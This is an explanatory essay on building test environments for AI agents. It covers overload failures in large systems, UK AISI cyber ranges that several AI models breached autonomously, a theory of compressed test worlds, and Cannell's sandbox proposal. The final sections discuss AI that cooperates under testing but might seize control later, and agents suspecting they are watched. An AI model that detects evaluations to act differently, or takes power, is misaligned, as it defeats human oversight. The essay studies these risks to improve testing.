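Repeated requests are the most common cause of overloads that continue after the original fault has ended. For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 750 (figures from a talk by Charapko, 2024). Programs that get no answer within a few seconds send the request again, up to twice. A brief network fault stops all the answers. When the network recovers, the service receives its usual 750 new requests a second plus up to 1,500 repeats, for a total of up to 2,250. A queue forms, and by the time the service reaches a request, the program that sent it has often stopped waiting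 and sent another. The service then spends most of its capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for, so the overload continues. Operators usually have to turn requests away until it clears.

With 300 new requests a second, the repeats could raise the total to only 900, and the service would recover without help. So the system would appear robust in a test with light traffic, or in one with normal traffic but no network fault.

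*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, based on a search of hundreds of public incident reports and a case from Twitter. The researchers attribute at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade to metastable failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures they studied, and outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. Some reports were vague, so the researchers had to use their judgement to decide which failures to include.

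Operators accept this risk because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, answers 90% of requests, the whole service can handle 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

The same example shows how a small copy could mislead someone testing an AI. Suppose an agent maintains such a service and clears the cache whenever it finds outdated answers. In a test copy with 200 requests a second, the database handles the load while the cache refills. With 3,000 requests a second, the same action could bring the service down for hours. The tester could inspect every program in the copy without finding the difference, because the programs might all be identical to the real ones.

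Metastable failures can also occur in small systems. Huang and colleagues reproduced several kinds in three small example applications, so a tester who knows the mechanism behind a failure can build a small test for it. But Bronson and colleagues say that how to systematically protect systems against unknown metastable failures remains an open problem. The engineer Brooker (2021) thinks their paper overstates how new the idea is, because people in control engineering and health care have long known about similar problems. If he is right, testers may be able to borrow some of those fields' methods.

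### Testing at full scale

Engineers can look for these faults in several ways without building a second copy of the whole system. One is to run many nodes on a single machine. The nodes then compete for the processor, and the delays produce false results unless the tester adjusts for them. If ten virtual machines share a computer, the tester can slow their clocks so that each advances only a tenth of a second for every real second. Each virtual machine then runs as if it had a processor to itself, but the test takes ten times as long.

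Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues found a faster method. They first ran all the nodes together and recorded the input, result and duration of each heavy calculation. In later runs, a node that reached one of these calculations waited for the recorded time and then used the recorded result. With 256 nodes on one 16-core machine, the recording took 7 to 125 minutes and each replay took 4 to 15 minutes. The number of false alarms was close to that in a real deployment. *ScaleCheck* (2019) describes a later version that ran up to 512 nodes on one machine, worked with four storage systems and exposed previously unknown faults.

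Skipping a calculation this way is legitimate because a computer has already done it once. But the recording covers only one run, with the messages in one particular order, so an agent that does something new will need results that nobody has recorded. Another emulator, Exalt, saves storage by keeping the size of users' data but discarding the contents. This works for testing how a storage system handles a large volume of files, but not for testing an agent that needs to read them.

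Other engineers extrapolate from small systems to large ones. In *Evaluating Scalability Bottlenecks by Workload Extrapolation*, Shi, Gan and Wang record the work that reaches one machine in a small system and use it to generate the work it would face in a large one. They rely on the observation that large systems often do the same things as small ones, only more times. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues combine mathematical models, simulators and emulators to predict when a service becomes vulnerable to such failures. Engineers can use both methods to decide where to look for problems, but they still have to include the mechanism that causes them.

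Engineers also test on the live system. In a gradual release, they install a new version on perhaps 1% of the servers, watch it, and extend it in stages. This catches many ordinary mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that engineers' errors, such as faulty code or settings, set off about 45% of the failures they studied. But a fault that occurs only when most of the servers run the new version will not appear until the last stages. Going back to the old version may not help, because a metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone.

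In fault injection, engineers switch off a live server or delay its messages to check that the service recovers. The traffic, the size and the settings are all real. But the engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, and they keep the disturbance small to protect their users, so it may be too small to start a metastable failure. Both methods would also let an AI agent under test act on real systems.

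### A company network built for testing AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. Before that, it relied largely on short, separate puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

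One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately included a sequence of weaknesses that leads to full control of it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and that models face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

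Other models soon completed the range too. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. By July, Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed it once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart still placed it well below the newest leading models on this range. But AISI had warned in April that, as models improved, ranges without defences would become too easy to tell the most capable models apart.

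AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. This time the designers planted no route to the goal. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its protections, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic defensive software.

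Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Two OpenAI models solved it in results published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

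Zero Energy is still very different from a working company's network. It is small and has no real users, no cloud services and none of the outdated equipment that builds up over the years. Its defensive software works automatically, but no security team investigates the alarms. Some of Windows' security features did not work well when one virtual machine ran inside another, so AISI had to turn them off, which made the simulated company less secure.

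The range also had an incorrect setting. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that this gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers had intended, though no login details. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review had missed the error. Real companies make mistakes like this too, but the test was supposed to begin further outside the network. AISI plans to correct the setting and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

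Some of these differences make the range easier than a real network and others make it harder. On a real network, a security team might notice an attack and stop it. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, said the test network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its results a minimum estimate of what the models can do, partly because better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. Haigh warns that the results do not prove a model could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or escape the notice of a capable security team. Both can be right, because AISI is describing the models' abilities, while Haigh is describing what would happen at a defended company.

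Comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones can't show how much a security team would matter, because neither range has one and the two differ in several ways at once. A more direct test, following Floyd and Paxson's advice to change one setting at a time, would be to run the same models on the same network with and without people defending it.

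## Does a test world have to be complete to be good enough?

A test network with no staff, customers or cloud services could still test an agent perfectly, as long as it gave the agent the same responses as the real network would. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) builds a mathematical theory on this idea. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer reads the signals from a brain in a vat and sends back plausible sensations. The brain may be unable to tell where it is, because it knows the world only through the signals it sends and receives. An AI agent likewise has only its own actions and the responses to them.

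The paper's example is a simple robot. Its testers, like Bostrom's simulators, can leave out whatever makes no difference to the inhabitant, in this case places the robot can't reach and details its sensors can't pick up. Rosas and colleagues write that such a compressed world could in principle be impossible to distinguish from a full simulation, however intelligent or powerful the agent is. The argument is sound, but how much testers can leave out depends on what the agent can do, and they can leave out the least when it can use a computer.

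### Interfaces and transducers

The theory starts from the interface, which is the statistical relation between an agent's sequences of actions and the outcomes it observes. Write aₜ for the action at step t and yₜ for the outcome. The interface is the collection of probabilities

p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

for every length t and every possible sequence of actions. An outcome may depend on anything the agent has done so far, but not on what it will do later.

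If two worlds have the same interface, an agent will produce the same records with the same probabilities in both, whatever rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. A more intelligent agent is no better at telling the worlds apart, because the data contain no difference for it to find. The tester doesn't need to know anything about how the agent works for this to hold.

A bare list of probabilities makes a hopeless simulator. With only two actions and two outcomes, there are already more than a trillion possible histories of 20 steps. A simulator needs a mechanism with a memory, and Rosas and colleagues use one called a transducer. It has a set of memory states. At each step it takes in an action, gives out an outcome and moves to a new state. In symbols, a transducer consists of the probabilities p(s₀) of starting in each state and a rule

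κ(y, s′ | s, a),

which is the probability that action a, taken in state s, produces outcome y and leaves the transducer in state s′. To find the probability of a series of outcomes, multiply these terms along each path through the states and add up the paths.

Every interface has at least one transducer. In the crudest one, the memory state is a record of everything that has happened. Rosas and colleagues compare this transducer to Funes, the Borges character who could not forget anything. An interface usually has many others, and a tester can use any of them because the agent can't tell them apart.

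### Merging states that behave alike

One way to shrink a transducer is to merge states that behave alike, using a relation called a bisimulation. It sorts the states into groups. Two states may share a group only if, whatever the agent does next, they produce the same outcomes and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. In symbols, s and s′ belong together if, for every action a, outcome y and group C,

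Σ κ(y, s″ | s, a) = Σ κ(y, s″ | s′, a),

where both sums run over the states s″ in C.

A simple procedure finds these groups, even though their definition looks circular because it refers to the groups themselves. The procedure first groups together states that give the same outcomes. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeats this until nothing splits. Each remaining group becomes a single state of the smaller transducer, which has exactly the same interface as the original.

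The outcome and the next group have to match as a pair, because two states can match on each separately and still behave differently. Suppose a red light in one state means the door will open next and a green light means it will stay shut, while in another state the colours have the opposite meanings. If each colour appears half the time, the door also opens half the time in both states, but an agent could easily tell them apart by seeing which colour comes before the door opens. The definition printed in *AI in a vat* checks outcomes and next groups separately, although its proofs use the pair. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) includes the pair in the definition.

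Rosas and colleagues illustrate the reduction with a robot that handles a deck of cards. The robot can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. They count 13! (about 6.2 billion) possible orders, which is the number for a deck of 13 cards. Suppose six of the cards are black and seven are red. The robot can't distinguish between orders that have the same colours in the same places, so merging them leaves 1,716 states.

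The paper goes further and describes a model with only about 13² states, or 169. It argues that the robot's next observation depends only on how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. That is true on the first pass through the deck. But if the robot keeps moving cards to the back, the first card returns to the top after 13 moves, and a model that keeps only the totals has no record of that card's colour. The mistake affects the example but not the theorems. A tester could easily make the same mistake by simplifying a world in a way that works until an agent does something slightly unusual for long enough.

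### How small can a test world get?

Merging states doesn't always produce the smallest possible transducer. Two transducers for the same interface can still differ after all possible merges.

Rosas and colleagues give a test that can sometimes show that a transducer has the fewest states possible. For a transducer with n states, each possible record of actions and outcomes gives a row of n numbers, which are the probabilities of getting those outcomes from each starting state. Suppose d is the largest number of these rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If d equals n, no transducer with fewer states can do the same job.

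The deck passes this test. For each order of colours, consider the record of a robot that goes once round the deck and sees the colours in that order. This record has probability one given that order and zero given any other. There are therefore 1,716 independent rows, and no smaller transducer is sufficient.

Strictly, the guarantee requires the replacement to work from every starting state. For example, a machine that tosses a fair coin, stores the result and reports it one step later has two states and two independent rows. But if the first result it reports is also random, a one-state machine that reports random tosses has the same interface. This objection doesn't apply to the deck, because the robot can find out the exact order of the deck's colours.

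When d is smaller than n, some of the states are redundant in a way that merging can't remove. Take a box with two switches, an example that is not from the paper. The agent can set both switches as it likes, and later look at one of them, but looking turns both off. An ordinary transducer needs four states, one for each setting, because each setting guarantees a pair of answers that no other setting gives. Yet the rows of probabilities are linked. For any record of what happens next,

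P(both on) = P(only first on) + P(only second on) − P(both off).

If the agent looks at the first switch, for instance, the chance of finding it on is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is correct. So d is three, and three of the settings are enough to work out the fourth.

A generalised transducer uses such links by allowing negative weights, called quasi-probabilities. The weights still add up to one, and every probability the agent could observe still lies between zero and one. In the box, "both on" becomes a mixture of the other three settings with weights 1, 1 and −1. Rosas and colleagues point out that a generalised transducer can always be reduced when d is smaller than n, and that practical algorithms exist for this. They know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary transducer.

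The drawback is that nobody can say what is happening in the simulated world. A simulator can't choose a state with probability −1, so it can't draw a sequence of hidden states to go with what the agent sees. The tester can still calculate the probability of each possible next outcome and draw one, which is enough to run a test. But if the agent does something alarming, the tester has no record of events in the world to examine, only lists of positive and negative weights.

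### What an agent could learn

Another way to build a test world is to start from what the agent could know. Two histories count as equivalent if they give the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. In symbols, histories h and h′ are equivalent if

p(yₜ, …, yₜ₊ₗ | h, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₗ) = p(yₜ, …, yₜ₊ₗ | h′, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₗ)

for every l and all the actions and outcomes in between. Each group of equivalent histories becomes one memory state. The result is the ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer), which Barnett and Crutchfield introduced in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). An agent with enough memory and computing power could keep track of its state exactly, because the current state, the action and the outcome together determine the next one.

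Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if knowing its state doesn't help predict future outcomes once the history is known. They prove that merging equivalent states in any predictive model produces the ε-transducer, though the states may have different names. The ε-transducer is therefore the smallest predictive model of an interface, and a tester can use it as a list of everything an agent could learn about the world through that interface.

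The smallest predictive model may be much larger than the smallest model of any kind. A simulator of the card deck can pick a hidden order of colours at each shuffle, which takes 1,716 states. A predictive model can contain only what the robot has seen, so it also needs a state for every way of knowing part of the order, which brings the total to about 3,400.

The gap between the number of states a simulator needs and the number a predictive model needs can be infinite. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with one hidden coin. The agent can have the coin tossed again or leave it alone, and at each step it gets a reading of the coin that is sometimes wrong. A simulator needs only two states, heads and tails. Suppose the readings are wrong 10% of the time. After one reading of heads, the agent should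 be 90% sure of heads, after two 98.8%, and after three 99.9%. Each further reading changes its predictions a little, so the predictive model has infinitely many states.

Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single test world is best for every purpose. Generalised transducers need the fewest states but are unreadable, while ε-transducers show what an agent can learn but can be large. A tester investigating an accident may instead want a world that runs backwards from the accident to its causes. A world can run backwards only if the later state and the action that led to it determine the probabilities of the earlier state, regardless of the agent's other actions. The robot's deck doesn't meet this condition because of the shuffle. If the robot could bring the back card to the front instead of shuffling, the deck would run equally well in both directions. When a world can't run backwards,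 the tester can still use the record to calculate which starting states were most likely.

### A counter that will not compress

According to the theory, a test world can leave out much of the detail in its scenery but almost none in its computers. The following example, which is not from the paper, illustrates this.

A counter stores a number in n bits and starts at zero. The agent can add one to it or read any one of its bits. After the highest number, the counter returns to zero. It has 2ⁿ states, and no two can be merged, because any two numbers differ in at least one bit, which the agent can read.

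The test from the theory confirms that no other transducer is smaller. For each number, there is a record in which the agent reads all n bits and finds that number. This record has probability one starting from that number and zero starting from any other, so d is 2ⁿ. The agent can reach any number by adding one enough times, so every state is needed. Allowing negative weights doesn't make the transducer smaller either, because there are no redundant rows.

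Now suppose the agent can add one to a counter, but can see only whether the number is odd or even. A test world then needs only two states, whatever the size of the counter.

| What the agent can see | States for 8 bits | States for 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any bit | 256 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| The lowest two bits | 4 | 4 |
| Only odd or even | 2 | 2 |
| Only the highest bit | 256 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

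In the last row, the agent can work out the number it started from by adding one repeatedly and counting the steps until the highest bit changes. This works even though the highest bit contains no more information at any moment than the lowest. To simplify a world safely, a tester therefore has to know that a hidden detail will never affect anything visible, however long the agent waits.

Most scenery meets that condition. If a mountain is visible from a window but the agent can't walk to it, dig into it or wait for it to erode, a picture of it is enough. A file server doesn't meet the condition, because the agent can fill it with random data and read the data back.

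A tester can make the test world smaller by limiting the agent's actions. This is legitimate if the agent will be just as limited in deployment, as when it only books appointments through a fixed form. But if the deployed agent will have a command line, a test that allows only the form evaluates the agent on a different job, however accurately it simulates the form.

### States are not running time

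The number of states doesn't measure how long a simulation takes to run or how much memory it uses. The 64-bit counter has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states but fits into eight bytes, and a processor can add one to it in a single step. It would need an enormous amount of memory only if somebody wrote out its rule as a table. Conversely, the generalised model of the box has fewer states than the ordinary one but has to store three weights, while the ordinary one stores two bits.

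A world with one state can also be very slow to build. Suppose it contains a single button, and pressing the button shows the first bit of the trillionth hash in the chain described earlier, starting from a fixed phrase. The answer never changes, so the transducer needs no memory, but whoever builds the world has to compute a trillion hashes to find the answer. The theory takes the rule κ as given and doesn't count the work of calculating it.

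Rosas and colleagues present their work as a response to the heavy computation that accurate simulation requires, but their theorems measure size by the number of memory states. A footnote mentions entropy, which measures how unpredictable the states are, as an alternative. Neither measures time, so a tester can't use the theorems to predict how long a test will take.

Three of the researchers behind the theory have since tried to make large models easier to run. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) splits a transducer into smaller ones that can work in parallel, each tracking only the part of the history relevant to it. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, for example, one module can track an agent's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Each module then needs 1,000 states, while a single transducer would need a million. The modules are also easier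 to understand than one large transducer.

So far the method covers only networks in which signals between modules flow one way. Many failures in real computer networks, including the metastable failures described earlier, depend on loops. To reproduce such a failure, a tester would have to keep the whole loop inside one module, which would make the saving smaller.

### Actions nobody has tried

Fidelity, as defined at the start, covers only the actions the tested system takes. The equivalence in *AI in a vat* is stricter because it covers every sequence of actions the agent could take. The definition of an interface requires this, so the result doesn't depend on the agent. A tester who drops this requirement can often use a much smaller world, but only for agents that behave as expected.

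Baltieri and colleagues show that the predictive model of their hidden coin alone is infinite, but a predictive model of the coin and a simple controller together can be finite. The controller they connect to the coin leaves it alone once or twice after each toss and then has it tossed again. It never gets more than three readings of the same toss, so only a few different beliefs about the coin ever arise.

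The finite model would pass every check against recordings of that controller, but if another agent left the coin alone for 50 steps, the model would have no basis for its answers. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from recorded runs may describe only the combination of the world and the agent in those runs. This is a danger for testers who train a simulator on logs of older agents, since they run safety tests partly to find out whether the new agent will do things the old ones didn't.

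A tester also has to know the true interface. For a card game it follows from the rules, but for a company's network someone has to measure or guess it. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that such tests depend on an accurate model of the relevant parts of reality, but they start from an interface or a working transducer and don't explain how to get one. Nobody could measure the interface by sampling every possible history even once, because an agent with two actions and two outcomes at each step has about a trillion possible 20-step histories.

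The lists of outcomes and actions also have to be complete, and the outcomes must include any delays a program can measure. Even the most powerful agent could not detect the compressed world if it were restricted to the listed actions, but a very capable agent might find an action that the tester had not thought of.

### Worlds that are almost right

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory deals with perfect reconstruction, and that merging states that are only roughly alike distorts the interface. They leave approximate models to future work. A tester will nearly always have an approximate model, so it matters how quickly small errors grow.

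Cifuentes gives a partial answer. Suppose merging changes the probability of any event in a single step by at most ε, whatever the state and the action. Cifuentes compares two worlds over many steps by adding up their differences, with a difference n steps ahead multiplied by γⁿ. Because γ is below one, later differences count less. The total difference is then at most ε/(1 − γ)².

The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so the bound limits the difference to a fraction ε/(1 − γ) of the maximum. If the error is 0.1% per step and γ = 0.9, where a difference 50 steps ahead hardly counts, the totals in the two worlds differ by at most 1% of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 10%. With γ = 0.999, it is 100%, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible difference.

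Without this discounting, there is no such guarantee. Cifuentes constructs pairs of worlds whose single steps are as close as anyone likes but whose long-run behaviour is completely different. For example, suppose a real server has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently at each step, and the tester merges the failed state with the working one because failures are so rare. The copy is almost perfect in any one step. But after 1,000 steps the real server has a 63% chance of having failed, and after 5,000 steps more than 99%, while the copy is still running.

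Competing smallest models remain a problem even when a model only has to be approximate. Cifuentes proves that some interfaces have ordinary transducers so different in structure that they can't be merged into a common one, even approximately. But with generalised transducers that allow negative weights, the smallest model of the tester's estimate maps onto the smallest model of the true interface with an error proportional to the error in the estimate. This holds if the interface needs only finitely many dimensions and the estimate is close enough. Cifuentes proves a similar result for predictive models under some further conditions. How close the estimate must be depends on the interface, so a tester who is still estimating the interface may not know.

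## Could an advanced AI be tested inside a closed artificial world?

Some situations are too dangerous to create in reality, so testers can't check a simulation of them against the real thing. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes one. Developers testing an AI can change it, shut it down or refuse to release it. Later, large numbers of AI systems may work throughout the economy with little supervision, and they might get a chance to take control from people permanently. An AI that behaves well during testing might not behave well then.

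An AI that cooperates while people are in charge might act differently once they no longer are. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, the king asks his daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom, and the two who flatter him show their contempt once he has given up power. The AI need not be lying during the test, since it might cooperate sincerely then and still act differently later.

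Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this by measuring cars on real roads and working out what the engine's software did. Neither method is easy to apply to AI. Nobody should give an AI a real opportunity to overthrow humanity to see what it does, and developers may not understand its inner workings well enough to predict what it would do.

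As one remedy, Karnofsky suggests simulating such opportunities and training the AI not to take them. This helps only if the AI would make the same choice in reality, so the simulated opportunity has to look real to it. The test therefore has to simulate a society that an ambitious agent could take over, not just a file server.

### Cannell's artificial world

*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposed raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they would believe they were human. They would have no wish to escape because they would not know an outside world existed. The operators could pause the virtual universe, rewind it and listen to the AIs' thoughts.

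At that time he also wanted the AIs to do useful research, including on faster computers, so their world needed technology. To keep them from discovering what they were, he suggested giving them some false facts that would make brains seem more powerful than they are and computers less powerful, so that AI would seem far off.

His later version, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022), better known as "LOVE in a simbox", is mainly about testing agents in simulation sandboxes, or simboxes. In the most elaborate simboxes, the inhabitants have no computers and no words for computation or simulation. Magic replaces technology, with spells that correspond to inventions such as nuclear weapons. Learning to use magic is a hard intellectual puzzle, so testers can also use it to measure how inventive the agents are.

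Taking out the computers removes the part of the world that is hardest to fake or compress. An inhabitant can still do sums on paper, but so slowly that the host can easily keep up.

The test would go roughly like this:

1. Developers choose a design for an agent, including its network, its way of learning and its basic motives.
2. Agents with this design grow up in the artificial world and learn everything they know there.
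3. The testers arrange situations in which an agent's decision matters a great deal to others who want something different.
4. Panels of human judges score the decisions, and the developers train simpler AI systems to predict the scores so that they can assess many more.
5. The developers repeat the test with more capable agents and richer worlds, and use the best design for the AI they release.

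Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which an agent changes the world in the direction others would choose if they could. He hints at a mathematical version, in which an agent gives n possible outcomes the values u₁ to uₙ and somebody else gives them v₁ to vₙ. The sum u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ is positive when their preferences mostly agree and negative when they mostly conflict. A full measure would add these sums over everyone affected and give less weight to the distant future.

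The last test comes when one agent has won enough magical power to decide the fate of its world. It can either sacrifice its own life to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of several finished worlds and letting them choose which winner's world to live in. He compares this with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from economics for judging a decision by how much it helps or harms everyone else.

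One good score would not be enough, because the same design could produce ruthless children and kind adults. Cannell expects his agents to start out selfish, since wanting influence over their surroundings helps them learn, and to come to care about others as they mature. If this change comes too early, the agent may learn too little, and if it comes too late, the agent may become powerful while it is still selfish.

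### What the inhabitants believe

The agents must not learn that anyone is judging them. Cannell would therefore let information flow out of the world but not into it, apart from what the designers put there at the start. He thinks the risk of an agent working out its situation is tiny. He compares such an agent to a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but more probably a farmer.

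Religion worries him more. In 2010 he considered playing a god who performed miracles and offered the AIs heaven or hell, to give them a strong motive to behave. By 2022 he saw such beliefs as a threat to the test, because an agent that expects a reward after death has a selfish reason to be kind. Its kindness is then weak evidence of what it would do without that expectation. Such an agent thinks it is being judged but takes its world to be real, so it has evaluation awareness without simulation awareness.

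Cannell would prefer the agents to be atheists, or to have a religion that judges people on something unrelated to kindness. He gives the example of the Aztecs, who believed that warriors killed in battle and women who died in childbirth went to accompany the sun. But he also points out that belief in an afterlife with some kind of judgement developed repeatedly in human history, so the designers would work against a strong tendency if the agents resembled people.

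He also acknowledges that Plato and some of the Gnostics came close to the idea of a simulated world without having computers, but replies that they were nowhere near able to break out of one. That answers the worry about escape. However, an agent can still spoil the test merely by suspecting that somebody is watching.

Readers in 2010 doubted that the deception would work. One asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could similarly fool a brilliant adult manipulator, and argued that intelligent inhabitants could find traces of the simulator's approximations. Cannell answered that beings whose eyes and brains had developed inside the world would have nothing better to compare it with. He also asked how the critic could be sure of not living in a simulation. The critic claimed to know only that nobody less intelligent had written it. When Cannell asked about simulators with very fast computers,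 the critic limited even this claim to worlds where computation takes noticeable resources, as it does for AI developers.

### How many minds can a host run?

Simulating scenery takes little computation, but simulating the minds in a society can take a lot. If the world contains no simulated computers, the earlier budget reduces to NA ≤ dR, where N is the number of inhabitants and A is now the operations per second each one needs. Running in real time, the same host, with R = 10¹⁸, could support 10,000 inhabitants at Bostrom's lowest estimate for a human brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, but only ten at his highest, 10¹⁷.

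Cannell estimated in 2022 that a cluster of 1,000 high-end AI chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, in real time or faster. This assumes that the agents share most of their skills, concepts and memories, because computer memory is scarcer than processing power. He warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. Sharing well short of that would still make the test less informative, because agents with nearly the same mind have less to disagree about.

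Peter McCluskey finds the general approach promising in *Blog post review* (2022), but his biggest concern is the shortage of computing power. He thinks a small village is probably enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy. Testers need a larger population to learn how an AI will treat outsiders, though he doesn't know how large.

Cannell replied that the minds would use almost all the computing power, and that training already involves running many agents in parallel. The designers could add simpler characters to make a city look crowded, as video games do. McCluskey was still sceptical but had no figures to settle it. The simpler characters help with the question about outsiders only if the agent takes them for people. Otherwise, its cruelty to them may mean no more than a player's cruelty in a game.

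A reader of the review thought computing power was a smaller problem than creating the inhabitants. They would have to be intelligent and humanlike for the test to be useful, and the reader doubted that anyone could make such minds without copying human brains into software. That objection has weakened since 2022, because language models now play human users in many safety tests. But these models learned to imitate people from modern text, so they know about computers, and a villager played by one could reveal that the world is simulated. Developers would have to filter everything the model wrote or train it on different text. McCluskey asks how much fiction people with a security mindset would have to write to fill many such worlds safely.

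Testing could also take too long. A commenter on Cannell's post, beren, pointed out that if the agents live at about the speed of real life, a childhood of several years takes several years to simulate, and a competitor could release a less carefully tested AI in the meantime. Cannell expects an agent to need about 20 years of experience, but he thinks many copies could gather it at once and learn about 100 times faster, which would cut the wait to around ten weeks.

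However, this gives the AI experience faster without making events in the simulated world happen any faster. A hundred copies that live for ten weeks each can give their shared mind about 20 years of experience, but none of them has kept a promise for ten years or seen an old ally become a rival. If slow changes in loyalty matter to the final choice, the testers would need to give the AI longer histories as well as more total experience.

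### Would an agent in a poor world be ambitious enough?

An agent in a simulated village may behave modestly because it has little to gain by doing otherwise. McCluskey worries that an AI would be less ambitious in a world with few apparent resources than in ours. A developer might then attribute the AI's modest behavior to good character when it was due to a lack of opportunity.

McCluskey therefore thinks most of these worlds should appear to have enough resources for computing on an astronomical scale. But an agent might try to use those resources, and the simulator would be unable to provide them. He guesses that the simulation would then shut down, largely because it would have no computing power left to do anything else.

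Cannell proposes separating minds from matter. In his worlds, minds don't run on anything made of atoms, so an AI can't turn land or metal into more thinking. The world can then look as large as ours with little computation, much as some games generate whole universes while the player explores them.

A closed artificial world can give an agent plenty of territory to seek, but it leaves out some of the best reasons for an AI to seek power. A real AI that gained control of a data centre could run faster or make thousands of copies of itself. In a world with magic, the designers could invent a spell that copied the caster's mind, but the computer hosting the simulation would then have to run every copy, adding the expense that the closed world was supposed to avoid. Without such a spell, the test can show how an agent treats others when it has an army or a doomsday weapon, but not when it can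 copy itself.

### From magic to programming

A related objection is that an agent's conduct in a world without programming is weak evidence of what it will do once it can program. In the real world it could write software that acted on its behalf, and might improve its own code or build a successor. The artificial world would not have tested its judgement about any of this.

A defender can reply that respect for other people's wishes is a general trait that doesn't depend on a world's physics or technology. If an agent respected those wishes in a million different situations, we might expect it to keep doing so after learning to program. The statistical support for this is limited. A million independent trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for situations like those in the trials, which deliberately excluded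 programming.

The designers could instead let the agents program through magic, for instance by combining simple spells into long sequences. This would make the test more relevant, but it would also teach the agents what computation is, which the designers were trying to keep from them. If the sequences could be long enough to do serious work, the host would have to run them.

### From the design to the product

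In most tests described so far, the developer releases the system it tested. Cannell mainly wants to test a design. The agents generally stay in the simbox, and often only their scores leave it. The developer then trains a new AI of the same design on real-world data. The test results therefore apply to the new AI only if the artificial world is enough like the real one and the agent that passed is enough like the one being released.

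Cannell himself explains why the second is uncertain. He writes that an agent's abilities depend mainly on the computing used for its learning, its training data and its design. In the simbox, poor data and limited computing help keep the agents safe. The released AI would have far more data and computing, so only the design would stay the same. As beren objected, Cannell's method for teaching an agent to care about others also depends heavily on the data, because the agent has to learn who the others are and what they want.

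Cannell's remedy is to run many tests with different worlds and levels of ability, and to look for regular patterns in how alignment changes. If a design's alignment scores remained high as its agents became more capable, developers would have some reason to expect the trend to continue, but they would still be extrapolating to an AI that had read about computers, simulations and perhaps the tests themselves. McCluskey considers a more specific danger, that something in the artificial world might prevent an AI from rapidly improving itself but be absent outside it. He puts the chance of this below 1% but thinks it deserves more thought.

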